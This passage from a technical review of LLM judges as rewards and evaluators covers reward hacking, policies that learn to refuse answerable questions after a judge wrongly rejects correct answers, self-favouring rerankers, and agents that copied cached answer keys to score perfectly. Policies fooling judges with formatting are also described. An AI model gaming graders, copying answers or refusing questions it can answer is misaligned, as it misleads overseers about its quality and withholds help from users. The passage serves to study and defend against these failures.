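| 0 | 15% | 31% |
| 4 | 41% | 85% |
| 8 | 81% | 91% |
| 12 | 76% | 97% |

The 12 questions account for about 490 of the 30,720 answers that a policy writes during training. Their influence is much larger because the policy can learn a rule from them that applies to new questions. Suppose a policy writes eight replies to one of these questions, seven with the right capital and one saying "I don't know". If the judge rejects the capital, each correct answer gets a reward of 0 and "I don't know" gets 0.5. GRPO then gives "I don't know" an advantage of +2.6 and each correct answer −0.4. The policy can extend "I don't know" to other former states because the question shows that the state is a former one.

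The judge's treatment of similar questions also matters, because the policy stops answering a specific category when the judge rejects that category but accepts similar ones. When Yue and Vance rejected whole categories but no capitals, the policies abstained on about 70% of all questions but refused at most 2% of those about capitals of former states. When a grader rejected correct answers about both former and present-day capitals, Llama learned to refuse many questions about both.

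The policy often went further than its judge, turning a strong tendency into something close to a fixed rule. Llama refused 62% to 95% of the capitals of former states that its own strict judge would have accepted.

The effect also occurred with a much less strict grader. When the grader accepted as many answers as the answer key did, rejecting the 12 answers raised Llama's refusals from 5% to 90%, while it abstained on less than a tenth of ordinary questions. These are small policies answering short questions, and Yue and Vance didn't establish whether the effect occurs with longer, open-ended answers.

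### Why the policy's own majority did better

Yue and Vance also trained the policies without a judge. They sampled 32 answers to each training question from the untrained policy. If at least 20 matched, they treated the shared answer as correct during training. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know".

This method scored within 0.2 points of the answer key on average (95% interval from 1.1 below to 0.7 above). The Qwen policy refused only 9% of the former-state capitals it had known, and the Llama policy refused 11%. Llama usually gives the same answer when it knows a capital, so all 12 training answers passed its own vote. The vote measures how consistent the policy is on each question and doesn't assess former states separately.

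The policy also didn't lose much by training without a grader's knowledge. Policies trained on the answer key or a far stronger judge were about as good at choosing which new questions to answer as the untrained policy could be by sampling 32 answers and abstaining where those answers disagreed. The graders' knowledge corrected only about one answer in 100.

The 20-vote rule was less strict than the panel, so the comparison isn't quite fair. When Yue and Vance required all 32 samples to agree, the policies refused 24% and 59% of the capitals, still well below the panel's 85% and 95%. A strict rule therefore leads to many refusals even without a judge.

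A policy's samples can also agree on a wrong answer. On one dataset, Qwen's answers were right half the time only when 29 of the 32 samples agreed, so the 20-vote rule rewarded too many errors, and training with it scored 3.4 points below training with the answer key. A developer needs some labeled questions to set the threshold. Longer training may also be riskier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grading errors, reports that training on a policy's own majority vote has repeatedly collapsed. Yue and Vance trained for only 120 steps, with votes collected beforehand and a KL penalty.

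### Evidence in favor of panels

No study published by early December 2026 seems to show that a panel of judges from different model families reduced reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi list combining judges among the remedies that nobody has tested in such training, but they overlook the two experiments on mathematics.

The most favorable results for panels involve weaker optimization. Afrin and Shihab's mixed panel of reward models overstated quality less than single models did in best-of-32 selection. One round of fine-tuning with Liu's consensus of three outside models gave most of the benefit of using true answers. These results suggest that a panel may help when optimization is limited, even if it fails under long training.

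The negative results also cover only relatively small judges, since none in the three training panels had more than about 13 billion parameters. A panel of the strongest current models might do better, but its members would probably still share some errors.

### Comparing the remedies

Stricter voting makes sense if false acceptances are the main danger. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that the same increase in the rate of selection errors added 2.3 times as much damage when graders wrongly accepted answers as when they wrongly rejected them. But the unanimous panel still accepted most wrong answers after training, and policies trained with the strict majority learned to refuse questions they could answer.

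A panel may help more by rejecting fewer good answers. Yue and Vance loosened their five-judge panel until it accepted as many wrong answers as single judges that were set to accept half of all answers. The panel then rejected 16% of Qwen's right answers and 30% of Llama's, while the single judges rejected 26% to 29% and 41% to 43%. They didn't train a policy on this looser panel, which still rejected four of Llama's 12 answers about former states. Four rejections by the edited strict judge were enough to cause widespread refusal. Before training, a developer can check for this problem by counting how often the panel rejects each kind of confident answer.

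More varied judges helped in the reward-model ensembles, but using judges from different families wasn't enough to prevent reward hacking in the LLM panels. The quality of each judge may matter more than the number of families. Claude Sonnet 5.5 alone preserved all the capitals that the five-judge panel lost, and Wang found that even judges of similar size differed greatly in how well they resisted hacking.

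Another option is to change how the judges work. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* reports that a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers. The figure fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer it can match exactly. On programming tasks, the same instruction helped a judge with 8 billion parameters but made one with 1.7 billion slightly worse. For questions without a single answer, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) suggests training the policy to argue both sides before a weaker judge.

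A small anchored share has the strongest direct evidence in these experiments, but 1% isn't a safe general rule. Gupta and Joshi describe one study where labels for 20% of problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. In another, preventing collapse required replacing the faulty grader with a perfect one on every other step, and even then the policy kept producing the exploit.

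Giving a judge the true answer doesn't always prevent reward hacking. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a small Qwen judge was given the true answer to every problem, but the policy still learned to fool it with meaningless formatting. Where an exact checker is available, it is a better basis for the reward than a judge that has the true answer.

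The same paper reports that either a KL penalty or a penalty on large gradients prevented the worst of this hacking. But KL penalties failed to prevent hacking of the fine-tuned judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, so a developer can't rely on a KL penalty alone.

Early stopping takes little extra computation and would have avoided the late collapse in Rentschler and Roberts's runs, although they note that the evaluator's weakness remains. Choosing when to stop also requires some measure of true quality, because the panel's reward was still rising when accuracy fell. Growing disagreement between judges can warn of reward hacking when the policy is exploiting only some of them. In Coste and colleagues' noisy-label runs, the variance between reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean reward. But disagreement doesn't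 reveal errors that all the judges share. Some damage also happens early. Yue and Vance's policies, for example, had lost most of the former-state capitals by step 120.

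## Testing the trained model against evidence the panel did not supply

A panel's reward can keep rising while the model gets worse, so the panel's scores can't show whether training worked. Grading a model with the judges that trained it, or with similar ones, is circular evaluation. Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, explains that such scores don't distinguish text that "sounds like what an LLM would write" from text that is useful to the reader. A better judge doesn't fix this, because the same approach still produces the work and grades it.

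Most of the evidence comes from search ranking. Rerankers and relevance judges both estimate how relevant a document is to a query, and researchers can compare their estimates with human grades from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations organized by the US standards institute NIST.

### When the grader helped to build the system

The simplest kind of circular evaluation uses the same judge to improve a system and to score it. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 60 search systems from a 2024 TREC competition, using an LLM judge called Umbrela. Umbrela and human assessors ranked the original systems similarly, disagreeing on about 8% of pairs of systems (Kendall's tau of 0.84). When the researchers reordered every system's results by Umbrela's grades, disagreement rose to 18% of pairs (tau of 0.63). Twelve of the reordered systems had an NDCG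 above 0.95 (1 is perfect) by Umbrela's grades, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human grades.

People judged the reordered results to be better, so Umbrela's grades were useful for building a search system, but the grades could no longer measure how good that system was.

Tau was only 0.44 among the top 20 reordered systems, but much of that further drop probably wasn't caused by circularity. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) reports that Clarke and Dietz saw tau between human and automatic grades fall from 0.89 over 75 systems to 0.51 over the best 20, without any reordering. Good systems are harder to tell apart, so a developer who compares strong models will see low agreement even with an independent judge.

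A judge can also favor models related to it. Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, used eight rerankers from three families as judges, having each label documents as relevant or irrelevant. In about 40% of comparisons, these judges agreed with human assessors at least as well as Umbrela did. But each tended to give the highest score to its own reranker and the next highest to others in its family. For example, the RankLLaMA judge with 7 billion parameters ranked its own reranker first and the 13-billion version second, and the larger judge ranked them in the opposite order.

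The model's preference for itself follows from the setup, because a reranker that sorts documents by score always puts the ones above its own cut-off first. Its preference for its own model family is more worrying for a developer who trains on one Qwen judge's labels and tests with another Qwen model, because the setup does not guarantee that result.

Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, compared LLM rerankers with artificial rankings of known quality. For each query, they took the 100 passages that a keyword search had found and sorted them by human grade to make a "perfect" ranking. They then made worse rankings by swapping some of the best passages with some of the worst. The table shows NDCG@10 on the 2019 TREC queries.

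| Ranking | By human grades | By Gemini 1.5 Pro's grades |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.892 | 0.864 |
| Perfect, then the best and worst passages swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Best LLM reranker (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Weakest LLM reranker (FLAN-T5-XXL) | 0.673 | 0.881 |
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |

Every LLM reranker scored higher than the perfect ranking when the judge graded the results. Balog and colleagues call this a significant bias toward LLM rerankers. Replacing the passages with versions rewritten by Gemini didn't significantly change the perfect ranking's score, so the preference didn't extend to LLM prose.

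The comparison is a little unfair to the judge. The perfect ranking was built from and scored with the same human grades, so any error by an assessor counted in its favor twice. A second group of assessors would also have scored it lower. The rerankers, like the judge, were all Google models, so the experiment can't distinguish a preference for LLM rerankers in general from a preference for Google's.

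### Rerankers that rose from last place to first

ZeroEntropy's zerank models learned from the preferences of an LLM panel. *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, September 2026) compared them with 11 other rerankers. An LLM, Qwen3.5-397B, compared documents in groups of ten and checked each document against five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it directly answers the query. A statistical model combined these judgments into relevance values between 0 and 1, which replaced the benchmark's labels in the calculation of NDCG@10.

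On NanoBEIR, a collection of 13 small search datasets, the three zerank models came last by the benchmark's own labels, with scores of 66.5 to 67.0 out of 100, compared with 74.7 for the leader. But by the LLM-based metric, zerank-2 and zerank-1 came first and second, with 87.2 and 87.1. The table shows the rank of zerank-2 on each collection. A smaller Qwen model was the judge for the TREC queries.

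| Collection | Systems compared | Rank by benchmark labels | Rank by LLM-based metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBEIR | 14 | 14 | 1 |
| BRIGHT | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| ViDoRe v3 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| TREC 2019 | 18 | 14 | 1 |
| TREC 2020 | 18 | 9 | 1 |

One explanation is that the judge was biased, since the zerank models learned what LLMs prefer and were then graded by an LLM. Among documents that the benchmark marks as relevant, the zerank models' scores followed the judge's more closely than other rerankers' scores did (a correlation of 0.79 against 0.63 on NanoBEIR). But Schmidt and colleagues point out that better rankings would also produce a closer match, even without a shared preference.

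The other explanation is incomplete labels. Benchmarks count a document without a label as irrelevant, so a reranker loses points for finding a good document that nobody has labeled. Schmidt and colleagues had 46 people grade 2,268 documents without seeing the labels or knowing which reranker had picked them. The graders judged 27.8% of the documents without a positive label to be useful, and 37.5% of those with a positive label to be not useful.

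Each person's grades also compared rerankers indirectly, by determining which of two top-five lists scored higher. In 66 cases, a zerank model scored higher than its rival on the LLM-based metric but lower under the benchmark's labels. The human grades put the zerank model ahead in 78.8% of these cases (95% interval 68.8 to 88.8).

The TREC results are less clear. Ungraded passages filled 8.9% of zerank-2's top-ten places, compared with 3.7% to 5.4% for the nine rerankers from other families that ranked above it over the two years. But missing grades explain only part of its low rank, because zerank-2 rose only to ninth in 2019 and fifth in 2020 when the ungraded passages were left out. In both years, the gap between zerank-2 and the leader was small enough that it could be due to chance.

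Missing and mistaken labels probably explain most of the jump on NanoBEIR, although the judge may still exaggerate the zerank models' lead. In the human study, the graders answered questions whose wording echoed four of the judge's five criteria, so their answers couldn't show whether those were the right criteria. Cohere funded the study and sells two of the rival rerankers, so it had no commercial reason to promote ZeroEntropy's models, though it did have an interest in its own metric looking good.

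To distinguish between the explanations, people would need to grade every document in the disputed top-ten lists, including those the benchmark never labeled. They would need to use the benchmark's definition of relevance and not see any LLM verdicts. If the zerank models stayed near the bottom, errors by the judge would explain the disagreement, and if they rose, the missing labels would explain it. A developer could also train the same reranker once on human preferences and once on LLM preferences. If the LLM-based metric gave the second version a larger advantage than people did, the difference would measure the bias.

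### A judge tuned on 15 examples

Checking a judge against people before using it as a test is sensible, but a small sample can mislead. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes tuning the prompt of an LLM that scored code quality from 1 to 5. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, the judge's scores exactly matched the reference scores 80% of the time. On the full set of 54, with the same prompt, they matched only 51.9% of the time.

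If the 15 directories are part of the 54, the judge matched the labels on 12 of the 15 (80%) and 16 of the other 39 (41%). The drop looks like overfitting, but part of it may come from mistakes in the labels. Senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories. A model had labeled the rest, after tuning brought its scores within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average.

Fifteen items would have been too few even without tuning. A match on 12 of 15 is compatible with a true rate from about 55% to 93%.

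Wahi also tried six versions of the prompt on the full set. Four attempts to improve the scoring instructions failed to raise agreement above its starting level of 46.3%. Having the judge write its reasons before its score, with the same scoring instructions, raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That is a gain of five matches on 54 items, and it needs to be confirmed on new items.

### A judge from a held-out family

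An exposure audit can detect known flaws before training, but only tests of the trained model show what it has learned. The cheapest test is to score its outputs with a held-out judge, one that supplied no training labels, as ShopRanker's developers did with DeepSeek. The developer should also score the starting model, then track the panel's and the held-out judge's scores during training. A growing gap between them suggests that the model is learning behavior that only the panel rewards.

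A judge can reveal a trick that works on another grader even if the two are not fully independent. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, falling scores from gpt-oss-120b showed that policies were hacking smaller judges trained on its labels. When those judges had 1.7 billion parameters, even policies trained against reasoning judges did this, though less severely.

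A judge from a different developer isn't necessarily independent. Kim and colleagues found that accurate models share more errors. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025) reports that, in virtually all cases, LLMs agreed with one another on essay scores more than they agreed with people. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), LLM judges repeated nearly all the errors that a different kind of judging model made confidently. Unstated conventions among the human raters could explain some of those "errors", and the study couldn't separate the causes.

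A held-out judge may also have a hidden link to the training data. *Preference Leakage* (2025) found that judges favor models trained on data from the judge itself, from an LLM with an inheritance relationship to it, or from another LLM in its family. A developer therefore needs to know which models wrote the training answers and which labeled them. Dietz and colleagues suggest using several judges and leaving out the vote of any judge that shares a lineage with the model under test.

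When several held-out judges vote, their verdicts aren't independent observations. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that in up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the calculation ignored the judges' shared errors. A check for favoritism should have judges related to a model and judges unrelated to it grade the same answers, as in *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), because otherwise a real difference between two models' answers can look like bias.

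A held-out judge can expose tricks that work only on the panel, but it can miss mistakes that most LLMs make. Changing how the judge evaluates answers may help more than using a judge from another model family. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, for example, a judge that first had to solve each problem itself rejected nearly all the wrong answers, including those it had previously accepted.

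### An answer key or a checker

When questions have definite answers, an answer key can expose wrong answers that every LLM judge accepts. It also reveals correct answers that the judges reject, including rejections that train a policy to refuse questions it could answer. The test questions must be new. Prompts whose correct answers were used to compute rewards during training can't also serve as independent evidence, even if they were only 1% of the training prompts.

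Answer keys can leak to the system being tested. In Wahi's early tests, agents with access to files found cached results, copied the expected answers, and scored 47 out of 47 on a set of contract questions. Without tools or cached files, the same system scored 68.1%. A faulty question revealed the copying, because no honest reading of the contract could produce its "correct" answer. Wahi now plants such a question in each test set, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation.

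Answer keys can also be wrong. In another of Wahi's cases, a data-processing fault marked a contract without required tax clauses as acceptable. The optimizer then deleted the correct tax rules from the system's prompt because they conflicted with the label. NanoBEIR's missing labels are a milder form of the same problem. A developer should therefore read a sample of the failures before trusting a drop in the score, especially when a new model gives answers unlike those the key's creators expected.

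An answer key tests only the answers it covers. A policy's final number can match a mathematics key even when its explanation is wrong, and the key can't show whether the policy has become worse at unrelated tasks, such as writing letters.

### A blind comparison by people

For open-ended tasks, people can compare the trained model's answers with the starting model's. They should see the two answers in random order, without the models' names or any LLM's verdict. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which people who saw an LLM's answer first often accepted it even when it was demonstrably wrong, so having people approve or correct a judge's verdicts is no substitute for this blind comparison. If people must review LLM verdicts, including a few deliberately wrong ones can show whether they are still paying attention.

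The number of prompts depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. Suppose people will prefer the new model on a share p of prompts, and the developer wants an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split at the usual 5% level. The number of prompts with a clear winner must be about

((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))².

| Share preferring the new model | Prompts with a clear winner |
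|---|---|
| 55% | 782 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |

The developer needs 194 prompts that produce a winner to detect a 60% preference. About 7% of the contests in Schmidt and colleagues' study had no winner, so at that rate the developer would need to prepare 209 prompts. The study's 66 contests were enough to establish a preference of nearly 80%, but a test of that size would usually fail to detect a 60% preference.

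The comparison needs more prompts when human reviewers are inconsistent. In the same study, two people who graded the same pair of lists favored the same list 72.1% of the time. If every case is equally hard and people err independently, each person picks the better list about 83% of the time, and a majority of three does so about 93% of the time. If the new model really is better on 65% of prompts, a single reviewer per prompt would prefer it on only 60% of them, so the comparison needs 194 prompts instead of 85. With three reviewers per prompt, it needs about 120 prompts but 360 reviews. If prompts are plentiful, using more prompts with one reviewer each therefore takes fewer reviews. Three reviews of the same prompt should count as one prompt, not three.

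Blind comparison by human reviewers can reveal a preference that LLMs have but people don't, such as a liking for too much markdown, but it is poor at catching mistakes that also convince people. Schmidt and colleagues' graders judged how relevant the documents seemed and didn't check whether they were true. A fluent but wrong medical answer may win unless the reviewer is a doctor or has time to look things up. Reviewers also can't stand in for readers whose needs differ from their own, so a model for children's homework needs reviewers who know what children can follow.

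### Results by category

An average can improve while one kind of answer gets much worse, as when policies stopped naming the capitals of former states. Breaking down the results by kind of answer can reveal this, and can also show where a judge is unreliable even if it agrees well with people overall.

Questions in HotpotQA, one of the NanoBEIR datasets, need two facts from two documents. The LLM-based metric graded each document separately, so a second document about the main fact could outrank the one with the missing fact. Schmidt and colleagues had three other LLMs choose between the benchmark's relevant documents and an equal number picked by their metric. The LLMs preferred the metric's choice 77.9% of the time over NanoBEIR as a whole, but they preferred the benchmark's in all eight decided cases on HotpotQA.

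The zerank models also did poorly on ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, which their overall rank does not show. They took the last three places by the benchmark's labels and three of the last four by the LLM-based metric. Someone choosing a reranker for debates would learn more from these results than from the dispute over the average.

Small categories give uncertain results. If the developer spreads 194 human comparisons over ten categories, each has about 19, and a 60% preference in one of them has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. Even 20 answers with no failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 14%. A developer who tests 20 categories at a 5% significance level should also expect one false alarm by chance.

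It makes sense to choose a few important categories in advance and give each its own full sample. In the other categories, a program can measure answer length and count refusals and cut-off answers, and the developer can collect more human comparisons wherever one of these measures changes sharply. These steps don't help with a category that has no prompts in the test set, or one that nobody thought to separate from similar categories.

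### A stopping rule fixed in advance

A developer who runs all these tests on every saved version of the policy and picks the best result is optimizing against the tests. If ten versions were no better than the starting model and their tests were independent, there would be a 40% chance that at least one looked better at the 5% level. Tests of neighboring versions are related, so the real risk is lower but still above 5%. If a held-out judge's scores are used to choose which version to keep, the judge is no longer fully held out, because its errors affect the choice.

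The remedy is to write down, before training starts, the rule for when to stop and which version to keep. For example, the developer might score the model every 50 steps on 200 fixed questions with an answer key. Training would stop if accuracy fell by more than a set amount, or if the panel's reward rose at three checks in a row while neither accuracy nor the held-out judge's score improved. The developer would then run the human comparison once, on the chosen version, with prompts that played no part in the choice. Wang took a similar precaution before a blind test by locking a selection with a hash, a digital fingerprint that would reveal any later change.

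The threshold has to allow for noise. With 200 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points, so a drop of two or three points may be due to chance. Wahi's system raises a warning when the score rises on the training cases but not on the held-out ones. Most of its held-out sets contained only four to eight cases, so one case could move the score by 12 to 25 points. On the largest set, the score rose by 11.1 points on 81 training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. Wahi treats this as evidence of a general improvement, although the held-out gain amounts to only two cases.

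A stopping rule prevents a developer from choosing a flattering result after the fact, but it works only for failures that its measurements detect. gpt-oss-120b's score was still rising for the Llama policy that had learned to refuse ordinary requests, so a rule based on that score alone would have let training continue.
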